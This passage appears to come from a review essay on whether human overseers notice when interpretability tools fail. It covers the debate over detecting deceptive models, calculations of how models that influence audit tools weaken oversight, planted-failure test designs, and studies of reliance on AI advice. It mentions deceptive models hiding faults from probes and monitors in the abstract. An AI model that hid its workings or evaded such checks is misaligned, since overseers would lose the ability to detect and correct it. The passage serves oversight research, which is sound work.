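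Nanda accepts that behavioural tests are weak against a model that knows when it is being tested, but he objects that people hold those tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has equally deep problems. Interpretability tools miss things, and nobody has a ground truth to measure them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules that no tidy explanation covers. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know how much of the model the search had covered, and whether 90% or 99.99% was enough. Nanda also says a capable model might learn to make its internal workings unreadable, but most of his reasons for doubting interpretability would apply even to a model that hides nothing.

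He is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. That fits the invented example, where an auditor can investigate a flag by other means but has no obvious next step after a clean reading.

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said he didn't expect any other method to provide a guarantee either, and compared the idea to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He said that finding deception "mediumly reliably" would still be very valuable. The interviewer mentioned that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, had reportedly caught harmful intentions 99.9% of the time. Nanda explained that the probes detected harmful requests from users, and warned that the figure would impress people more than it should because hardly anyone had yet had the chance to try to defeat them. The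 adversary in that case is a user, but the caution applies equally to a model under audit. As with the 90% in the invented example, an overseer can't learn from a detection rate measured when nothing resists the tool how many flags a bad model could escape.

Nanda therefore wants interpretability to be one layer of several. Probes need little enough compute to run all the time, and they could trigger checks that need more. Steering might stop a model from recognising a test, and internal evidence could suggest explanations for strange behaviour that researchers then confirm in other ways. He argues that even a tool that misses a lot helps if its misses differ from those of the other layers.

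A second tool helps much less if bad models can influence it too. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that the auditor adds a tool that is just as accurate as the original and makes its errors independently. If bad models can influence only the original tool, two clean readings leave a 0.5% chance that the model is bad. If they also escape 80% of the new tool's flags, the chance is 4.2%, only slightly lower than with the original tool alone.

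Several people who replied to Nanda agreed with his conclusion but disputed parts of his argument. A researcher in AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, thought he relied too much on reading a model's written reasoning. The models that most need control may reason in a form that people can't read. If so, one of his more promising layers of defense would fail when the other layers were also most likely to be tested.

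Another reply argued that the guarantee could be preserved if someone who understood 99.9% of a model ran only that part and discarded the rest, along with anything that might be hidden there. Nanda answered that the understood part might not be what it seems, because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that is missing from its labels. Another participant estimated that existing explanations accounted for only 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they addressed, so the proposal was far from practical.

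One objection, which favours interpretability, is that behavioural tests may look better in research than they would on a real product. Models with hidden behaviours often reveal them under simple questioning, but nobody has spent much effort on making these models sound trustworthy, whereas companies train their commercial chatbots heavily to come across as friendly. Internal evidence might hold up better, and Nanda agreed with this in principle. This is a good reason to keep using internal evidence, but a reading that shows no problem still isn't conclusive.

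*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) is the most developed defence of a more ambitious programme. Gao, writing for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully, because they often can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is scheming. He compares relying on behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. He also points to progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a model completes a simple sentence. His group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, although in models it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

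In the discussion under Gao's essay, a supporter suggested that full understanding might be more robust than a simple detector, since relying on any detector creates an incentive to hide from it. A critic replied that this asks too much of people, who would have to take in all the detail of the model to be sure that no hidden structure overturns an answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress on test tasks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) describes both programmes as partly right but incomplete.

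Gao and Nanda mostly disagree about which tools are worth trying to build. Gao's essay supports Nanda's view of the tools available at the time, because Gao concedes that every technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. An overseer who clears a model based only on a clean reading is trusting the tool to do more than either Gao or Nanda claims it can.

### Imitating the error without a deceptive model

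An experimenter can reproduce this pattern of errors without a deceptive model. They start with a set of models whose faults they already know, such as models with hidden behaviours. For some of the faulty models, they replace the tool's incriminating output with a clean one, and they leave the outputs for good models unchanged. The tool's real outputs for good models make suitable replacements because they have the right length, style and level of detail.

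To test whether the location of the errors matters, a comparison group of overseers should see the same number of wrong outputs spread across good and bad models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each overseer judges 20 bad and 20 good models, and the tool is right about 18 of each. The experimenter then reverses eight correct outputs. If four are for bad models and four for good ones, an overseer who copies the tool gets 28 of the 40 verdicts right and approves six bad models. If all eight are for bad models, that overseer still gets 28 right but approves ten bad models. Because the overall score is the same in both cases, the experimenter has to count the approved bad models separately.

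The targeted errors are also harder to discover by following up on the tool's flags. With scattered errors, the tool raises 20 flags, of which 14 (70%) are correct. With targeted errors, it raises 12, of which 10 (83%) are correct. An overseer who investigates only the flags would conclude that the tool is more reliable when its errors are targeted, although it is more dangerous then. To find the planted errors, the overseer has to check some clean readings too.

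Overseers must be able to check the tool's output, so the fault should leave evidence elsewhere, such as in the model's transcripts or training data. The tool should still correctly flag some bad models. It should also correctly report some good models as clean even though they behave suspiciously. Otherwise an overseer could do well by rejecting every clean reading that comes with odd behaviour, and the experiment would reward needless distrust.

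The planted errors fall where a model that influences the tool would put them, but they don't adapt as such a model could. A capable model might hide the same fault from several tools at once or learn which checks its overseers usually make. An overseer who misses the planted errors would probably miss the model's too, but catching the planted ones is weaker evidence that the overseer would catch the model's. The experimenter can make the test harder by planting matching clean outputs from another tool on the same bad models, so that comparing the two tools no longer exposes the error.

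## How is noticing a tool failure told apart from deferring to the tool?

The number of verdicts an overseer gets right may not show whether they check the tool. When the tool rarely fails, overseers who never check it can even score higher than those who do.

### Why average accuracy rewards deference

Two hypothetical overseers would each be right 60% of the time without the tool. One, the copier, accepts every output. The other, the checker, doubts 70% of wrong outputs and 20% of sound ones, and uses her own judgement when she does. She reaches the right answer on 92% of sound outputs, because she accepts 80% of them and gets 60% of the rest right by herself. She reaches the right answer on 42% of wrong outputs, which is 60% of the 70% she doubts.

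| Share of outputs that are wrong | Copier's accuracy | Checker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 89.5% |
| 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |

When five of 100 outputs are wrong, the checker on average correctly judges 2.1 cases that the copier gets wrong, but misjudges 7.6 that the copier gets right. A developer who compared only their total scores would therefore choose the copier.

More generally, let w be the share of wrong outputs, a the overseer's unaided accuracy, N the share of wrong outputs she doubts and D the share of sound ones she doubts. Her accuracy is

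(1 − w)(1 − D(1 − a)) + wNa

and she beats the copier when w/(1 − w) is greater than D(1 − a)/(Na). Here the right-hand side is 0.19, which puts the tie at 16%. At a 5% failure rate she would still be the better choice if a wrong verdict on one of the tool's failures cost more than about 3.6 times as much as a wrong verdict on a sound output. That could easily be true if the failures hide dangerous models.

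The example assumes that her judgement is equally good whether the tool is right or wrong. If the cases the tool gets wrong are also harder for people, checking helps even less.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, report a similar conflict in real data. They compared two ways of combining people with an AI across ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the first method, a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. In the second, the person and the AI decide separately, and another person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The second method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the gains on its correct answers outweighed this loss. Someone who mainly wanted to catch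 the AI's errors would therefore have chosen the method with lower overall accuracy.

### Counting doubts on wrong and sound outputs

An experimenter can avoid this problem by reporting N and D separately. N is the noticing rate and D is the rate of needless distrust:

N = wrong outputs doubted / all wrong outputs
D = sound outputs doubted / all sound outputs

How often people reject an AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones can each mislead when reported alone. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Much of what looked like noticing the AI's errors was therefore a general reluctance to change their minds.

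Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates in a way that separates skill from willingness to doubt. It assumes that each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that she doubts the output when this evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies from case to case along two bell curves of equal width, one for sound outputs and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, then

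d′ = z(N) − z(D)
c = −½[z(N) + z(D)]

For the checker, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. A d′ of zero would mean that she doubted wrong and sound outputs at the same rate. The positive c means she is slightly reluctant to doubt. Another overseer who doubts 95% of wrong outputs and 61% of sound ones has the same d′, with a c of about −0.96. He catches more failures only because he is more willing to doubt any output.

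The sign of c depends on what the experimenter counts as a hit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when language models act, and a positive c in that paper means reluctance to act. Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, so a positive c in their analysis means reluctance to accept advice. Under their convention, the checker's c would be −0.16 and her d′ would stay the same. The rates above for their pooled data give a d′ of about 0.43, well below the checker's.

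The formulas don't work for an overseer who never doubts an output, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of doubted outputs and 1 to each total. With 20 wrong and 20 sound outputs, this gives this overseer a d′ of 0 and a c of about 2. A d′ of 0 doesn't prove that he can't tell wrong outputs from sound ones, since he may never have tried.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection as a framework for human oversight of both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They note that a study of unfairness first has to choose a standard of fairness. Interpretability outputs raise a similar problem. A description that gets the theme of a passage right but invents a king is accurate enough for an auditor who wants to know the topic, but wrong for one who wants to know which facts the model has recalled.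 The experimenter has to decide which use matters before scoring participants' doubts as right or wrong.

### Judgements before and after the tool

To count doubts, researchers need a visible sign of doubt. A common one is whether people change their answer, and researchers can check this by asking for a judgement before and after the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) define two scores based on this switching in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

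Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right:

RAIR = times the person switches to the correct advice / all such cases

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

RSR = times the person keeps the correct answer / all such cases

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME, a feature attribution method.

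| | RAIR | RSR | Switched after wrong advice (1 − RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.6% |

People who saw only the advice switched about as often when it was right as when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.04 (last column). They kept most of their correct answers because they seldom switched, whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice well, although Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that they could. Highlighting widened the gap between the two switching rates, but the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

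A study that reports only one score could favor a tool that makes the other worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Adding the two kinds of correct response together can also hide the problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant, so there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

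Switching scores leave out every case where the person's original answer matches the AI's, because an unchanged answer then can't show whether the person relied on the AI. In a model audit, these could be the most important cases. Suppose an auditor already expects a model to be safe, and the tool gives a wrongly clean output. The scores exclude her case whether she investigates and finds the fault or approves the model. Experimenters who use switching scores should report such cases separately. Asking overseers for a verdict before they see the tool's output may also make them think harder than they would at work.

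### A benchmark for what the overseer could have achieved

None of these scores measures how much harm an overseer's mistakes cause. Conventional measures can also conflict. If a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. Yet a count of the errors may show that most came from following the AI when it was wrong.

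Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, try to resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone chooses the AI's recommendation over their own. The framework then uses four average scores:

- R₀ is the baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
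- R is the benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and chooses between them as well as the evidence allows.
- Rᵐ is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach with the same reliance level as the real person.
- B is the real person's score.

The most that combining the two can add is Δ = R − R₀. The person's shortfall from the benchmark then splits into two parts:

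reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ
discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose an overseer and a tool each judge 100 models. Both are right on 54 and both are wrong on six. They disagree on the other 40, where the tool is right on 30 and the overseer on ten. The baseline is the tool's own score, 84. If the evidence is good enough to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 94. The overseer follows the tool in 28 of the disagreements, close to the ideal 30, but in four of those her own answer was right. She also rejects the tool six times when it was right. As a result, she scores 84, the same as the tool alone.

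An ideal decision-maker who followed the tool 28 times would have scored 92. Of the ten points she lost, two are therefore reliance loss and eight are discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would recover at most two points. To recover the rest, she would need a better way to recognise when the tool is wrong.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people relied on it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

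Another reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, meaning that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. A planted-failure test can have the same problem if overseers have no good evidence of their own, because deferring to the tool is then close to the best they can do.

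The scores are payoffs, so an experimenter can penalise approving a dangerous model more than delaying a safe one. This removes the bias towards the copier if the penalties are realistic. Estimating the benchmark is harder. When every case is a different text, Guo and colleagues mainly use an upper limit that assumes the ideal decision-maker already knows which recommendation was right. Their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, but a test with only a few dozen models would leave a wide margin of error.

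### What the overseer blames

Every measure so far groups all doubt together. An overseer using an interpretability tool may doubt the tool, the model or the data, and only doubt about the tool counts as noticing that the tool has failed.

Suppose an experimenter takes a saliency map from one chest X-ray and attaches it to another. The map now highlights a corner where the hospital prints a label. One radiologist rejects the classifier after concluding that it is reading the label. A second blames the training data and asks for images without labels. A third asks someone to redraw the map. A researcher who used a questionnaire to ask whether they had concerns would count the first two as having noticed the tool failure. But both deferred to the tool, because they accepted the map as an accurate report of what the classifier does. In a survey, data scientists who saw scrambled tool outputs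 directed their doubts at the model.

When the tool wrongly reports no problem with a model, an overseer who rejects the model has overridden the tool, but she may have done so because of a suspicious transcript, without concluding that the tool was faulty. Her verdict on this model is right, but she may trust the tool just as much on the next one.

The experimenter can also ask what the overseer would do next. Rerunning the tool suggests doubt about the tool, and retraining the model suggests doubt about the model. Looking through the training data is ambiguous. The researchers who followed up the "first language is Russian" description of Claude Opus 4.6 did this, and their search could have exposed a fault in either the tool or the data. The experimenter can then ask what the overseer expects to find and what result would change her mind. These questions should be open-ended, because listing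 "the tool is broken" as an answer would suggest it to people who hadn't thought of it.

### Stated trust and behaviour

Trust questionnaires are much easier to run than these methods, but they are a weak substitute. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting words raised the share of correct advice that people adopted by nine percentage points, but their average trust rating barely changed, from 4.45 out of 7 without highlights to 4.40 with them. Measuring only trust would have missed the effect.

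*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, so low stated reliance may sometimes be a sign of checking.

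In other studies, ratings and behaviour change in the same direction. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, gave 162 people a supposed machine learning system that predicted strokes, rain and whether water was safe to drink. Its predictions were random, and the researchers chose cases so that half were right. One group also saw explanations, such as that 86% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. The figures were real but played no part in the prediction. When the system disagreed with their first answer, people who saw explanations had about twice the odds of switching to its prediction (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56), and they also said they trusted it more.

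But the analysis of switching pooled right and wrong predictions, so it can't show whether the explanations made people worse at spotting the system's errors. It does show that the explanations made people follow the system more, which was unwarranted because the system was random. The researchers would have to report switching separately for right and wrong predictions to test whether people became worse at spotting errors.

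### Right answers without catching errors

A person working with an AI can outperform either one alone even if the person never catches an error. This matters for scalable oversight research, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people without the model or the model alone. Participants reported strategies, such as cross-examining the model, that seemed to explain their success.

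Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, and does equally well on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. Together they score 40% plus 70% of the remaining 60%, or 82%. This is higher than either scores alone, even though the person detected no errors in the answers they took from the model. If the model improves until it knows everything the person knows, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

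The transcripts fit this account on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on factual subjects. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best on questions where they sent none. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. People probably ask more about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless, but it makes cross-examination a less convincing explanation for the gain. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on the other task, where participants could rarely know the answer themselves because the questions were about stories too long to read in the time allowed.

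They also ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers raised their accuracy to 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The second experiment gave people a much better chance to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and knew that these were usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received guidelines from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. People with the guidelines were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference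 that was not significant. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who copied them without doing any research would have done at least as well.

Participants estimated how likely each answer was at the start, after seeing GPT-4's answer, and again after their research. When GPT-4 was wrong, the research on average made them more confident in its answer. They moved towards its wrong answers less than towards its right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But many treated finding no contradicting information as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." That participant attributed their lack of understanding to the difficulty of the subject and did not doubt the AI.

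These people tried to check, so they did not defer, but their final answers alone would not have shown that. The same was true of the counts in Skitka's flight simulator. An experimenter therefore needs a log of what each overseer examined, as well as judgements before and after. The log should also record whether the overseer ever reached the evidence that would have exposed the error. Experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's guidelines on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so many participants may never have come close to that evidence.

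The experiments tested a model's answers to exam-style questions. An auditor who checks a tool's output against a model's internals has a different task, but the failure rate matters in both. Recchia and colleagues note that many oversight studies assign the AI to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which gives equal numbers of right and wrong cases to compare. Judges in those studies therefore have no reason to expect the AI to be right, whereas an auditor whose tool has been right for months does.

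## Do data scientists notice when a tool's output has been scrambled?

Data scientists know how to check a chart against the data and the model behind it, so they should be harder to mislead than most overseers. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) by watching 11 practitioners use a working tool on a dataset with known faults, then surveying 197 others, about half of whom saw scrambled charts.

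### Faulty data and a sound tool

The dataset came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, and they built six such problems into the task. For example, they changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners. The model then learned that 38-year-olds tend to be high earners, and a chart of the effect of age showed a spike at 38.

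Each participant received a printed tutorial and a code notebook containing the data, a trained model and a tool. Six people used an additive model from the InterpretML software package, and five used SHAP to explain a model built from many decision trees. Both models were right about 90% of the time on new data. The researchers credited participants with finding a problem if their answers expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

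| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three different names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into bins such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 |
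| Too little evidence to debug | Asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, according to the paper (the counts in the table give 2.6). This average overstates how much they noticed on their own, because 18 of the 29 finds came from the two problems that the questions brought up. Participants found the other four problems, which were faults in the data, in only 11 of 44 chances. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0, on a scale of 1 to 7.

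One participant saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another checked by comparing average ages in the data and was reassured when the result matched SHAP's. But the researchers had put the fault in the data, so a test on the same data was bound to match.

The charts were correct here, so there was no tool failure to notice. Participants missed a fault that the charts showed. Several said they trusted the tool partly because it was public and popular, even though they didn't fully understand it. Two others made little use of it. One of them couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores and wanted to go back and check every answer.

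### Moving the feature names

For the survey, the researchers used the same data, models and tools, but made the tool's output wrong for some respondents. They rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. Suppose marital status contributes 1.2 to a prediction and native country contributes 0.05. In the scrambled chart, "native country" is next to the longest bar and "marital status" is next to the shortest. The bars, numbers and layout are unchanged, as in the shuffles researchers have since used to test AI auditors.

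The change affected the overall ranking of features and the charts for single predictions. The researchers don't describe any change to the third type of chart, which shows how the prediction varies with one feature such as age.

Respondents had to rate their machine learning experience as at least 3 out of 7. The researchers removed 56 of the 253 respondents for writing gibberish or repeating the same text in every answer. That left 100 people with normal charts and 97 with scrambled ones, divided about evenly between SHAP and the additive model. In a survey that took about 44 minutes, they answered questions about the charts, rated their confidence and said whether the model was ready for deployment.

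The researchers had preregistered eight outcomes, meaning that they had recorded what they would compare before analysing any data.

| Outcome | Scrambled compared with normal charts |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower, F(1,101) = 25.05, p < 0.001 |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No significant difference |
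| Accuracy at reading the charts | No significant difference |
| Mental effort | No significant difference |
| Rating of the model's readiness for deployment | No significant difference |
| Stated suspicions about the data or model | No significant difference |
| Stated suspicions about the tool | No significant difference |

The drop in confidence in the model was large. Depending on how many people entered the test, an F of 25.05 corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.7 to 1 standard deviations. (The 101 in brackets implies about 105 respondents, not 197. Some percentages elsewhere in the paper don't fit 197 people either, so several analyses may have covered only about half the sample.)

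Accuracy at reading the charts couldn't have shown who noticed the scramble. A typical question was which feature the tool ranked third, and someone who had realised the names were wrong would still have given the name on the chart.

### Blaming the model for the tool's fault

Respondents in both conditions judged the same models, and only the charts differed. Yet people who saw scrambled charts lost confidence in the model, while their confidence in the explanations stayed about the same. They seem to have deferred to the tool and blamed the model, like the radiologist who rejects a classifier because of a misplaced saliency map.

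An auditor who made this mistake would send a sound model back for retraining and leave the broken tool in use for the next audit. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a similar 2019 finding by Nourani and colleagues that meaningless explanations made it harder for 60 participants to judge how well an AI system performed.

Even the lower confidence in the model had no detectable effect on decisions. Across all conditions, about two thirds of respondents favoured deploying the model, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating for deployment. Most of those in favour relied on intuition from earlier projects, while others made up a story to fit the chart. One respondent who saw scrambled SHAP charts decided it made sense that a person's education, job and marriage explained a high income. Another, with four years' experience,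 saw scrambled charts from the additive model and wrote that they "don't see any red flags as confirmed by the explanations".

It was reasonable for the respondents to suspect the model first, because models often learn strange things from their data and tools rarely put the wrong names on their bars. If one model in ten relied on odd features and one chart in a thousand had its names mixed up, an odd chart would be about 100 times more likely to come from an odd model than from mixed-up names. The census data also included race and native country. If scrambling had put either at the top of a chart, the model would have looked discriminatory, which is a familiar and serious fault.

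Survey respondents also couldn't test the chart, because they saw images and the results of some standard commands but couldn't run anything themselves. With access to the model, a data scientist could shuffle the values of the feature ranked most important and see whether the predictions changed. If they barely changed, the ranking would be suspect. So the survey is good evidence about whom people blame when an output looks wrong, but weaker evidence about whether they would have checked it.

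### Experience and caution

Respondents who had used machine learning for longer gave the model lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately. More experienced respondents also tended to be less confident in the explanations (a correlation of −0.17) and in the model (−0.27). These correlations account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong. The researchers had not preregistered any of these comparisons.

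Respondents can also be cautious without noticing that a chart is scrambled. These analyses pooled people who saw normal charts with people who saw scrambled ones, and did not score noticing separately from needless distrust, so experienced respondents may just have been more critical of both kinds of chart.

Few respondents understood the charts in any depth. When the researchers asked what the axes represented, only 5.6% could accurately describe the score on the charts for single predictions, and only 1.9% could do so for the other two types of chart. About half showed no understanding, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. It would be hard to suspect the tool of a fault without knowing what its scores should mean, although a person could still find it odd that a trivial feature ranks first.

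Respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with more confidence and less mental effort. Those who saw scrambled versions of the additive model's charts were also more sceptical of the model than those who saw scrambled SHAP charts. Three of the paper's authors had helped write InterpretML, so an independent comparison of the two tools would be useful.

An additive model also carries its own risk of false reassurance. Its curves are exact by construction, but software can still print the wrong name under a correct curve. *Position* (2026) surveyed researchers and practitioners about how they had evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Some of the nine who used only interpretable models replied that the model was inherently interpretable, which is a fair answer about the curves but not about their labels.

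### How far the survey's result reaches

Seven of the eight outcomes showed no significant difference, but the scramble may still have affected them. With about 100 people in each condition, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations or more, but would have missed a difference of 0.25 more often than not. If some analyses covered only half the sample, they could have missed larger effects.

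The results on stated suspicion are even weaker, because few people in any condition wrote down a suspicion. If scrambling the charts had doubled the number of people who doubted the tool, from five in 100 to ten in 100, the difference would still not have been close to significant. A few respondents may well have noticed the scrambling.

However, if confidence in the explanations had dropped as much as confidence in the model, the drop would almost certainly have shown up. It is therefore safer to claim that respondents mainly blamed the model than that nobody blamed the tool. A direct test would check whether the scramble widened the gap between each respondent's two ratings.

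The sample also limits the result. The researchers recruited through mailing lists at one large technology company and through social media, and offered a $20 gift card. Their gibberish filter removed more than a fifth of the replies, but it could catch only the most obvious bad ones. People who exaggerated their experience to get the gift card would have made data scientists look worse at reading charts than they are.

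The scramble also made a model with ordinary priorities look strange, which is close to a wrongly incriminating output and gives the overseer a reason to be suspicious. A wrongly clean output would show a sensible ranking for a model that relied on something it shouldn't. The survey didn't test this, but respondents who questioned an odd-looking chart so little would probably have questioned a normal-looking one even less.

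### Faster and less accurate with a tool

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on why practitioners use these tools so uncritically. The paper's explanation is bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and information "satisfice", meaning they stop at an answer that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. A clear chart gives them such an answer almost at once.

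The preregistered experiment involved 119 practitioners, who had used machine learning for 40 months on average. They answered five questions about a model trained on the same census data, again with the false ages and the duplicate education feature. The control group of 25 had no interpretability tool but could write their own code, with hints and links to help. Two groups saw static charts, one from an additive model and the other from SHAP. The last two groups had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let them change a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

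| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 25 | 19.7 | 59.2% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Additive model charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44.2% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42.4% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 40.9% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 41.7% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The paper describes people with tools as 17% less accurate, but the gap is 17 percentage points. People with tools scored barely above the 40% expected from random guessing, since each question had five options and two counted as correct.

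The researchers had written the options to show how people went wrong. One wrong option matched a quick look at the chart, another matched a common assumption about income, and the third was not plausible. If people were satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer, their extra errors should mostly have been plausible ones. The paper's counts support this only in part. Plausible errors rose from about 35% of answers without a tool to 43% with one, while implausible errors rose from 6% to 15%. More than half of the extra errors were therefore not the kind expected from satisficing. Some people with tools may have just been clicking through.

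The difference in time is also hard to interpret. People without a tool had to write code to get any charts, which takes time whether or not they think carefully. But they also read far more of the documentation, and writing the code may have taught them something about the model. Kaur and colleagues had expected the interactive tools to make people slow down and think, but these tools took more effort to use than the static charts without improving accuracy, and participants described them as stressful and burdensome. The six law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's follow-up, who could ask for different explanations of a bail model, had seemed to benefit from interaction, but they had a specific worry about race and a much simpler way to pursue it.

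Experience did not predict whether people settled for a good-enough answer, although people who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the option that matched a quick look at the chart. Participants who answered more accurately tended to be less confident in their answers (a correlation of −0.25) and more likely to think that the data had errors (0.30). These correlations don't show that doubt makes people more accurate. They may only reflect the difference between having a tool and not having one, because the control group was both more accurate and less confident than the others.

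All the tools in this experiment worked correctly, so it couldn't measure whether people notice a wrong output. But it helps explain the survey's result, because someone who answers five questions about a model in four minutes has hardly any time to check whether the chart is right.

### Newer studies without a scramble

No published study up to October 2026 appears to have repeated the scrambled survey with data scientists. Two studies from 2026 test parts of the account with tools that worked as intended.

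Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied the question in fraud detection. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with or without an explanation. The explanations used eight versions of Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a feature when measuring its contribution. If a model adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income, an applicant's $60,000 income contributes 120 points when compared with zero income, but 20 points when compared with an average income of $50,000. Each figure is correct for its comparison, but an analyst who sees one bar chart won't know which comparison was used.

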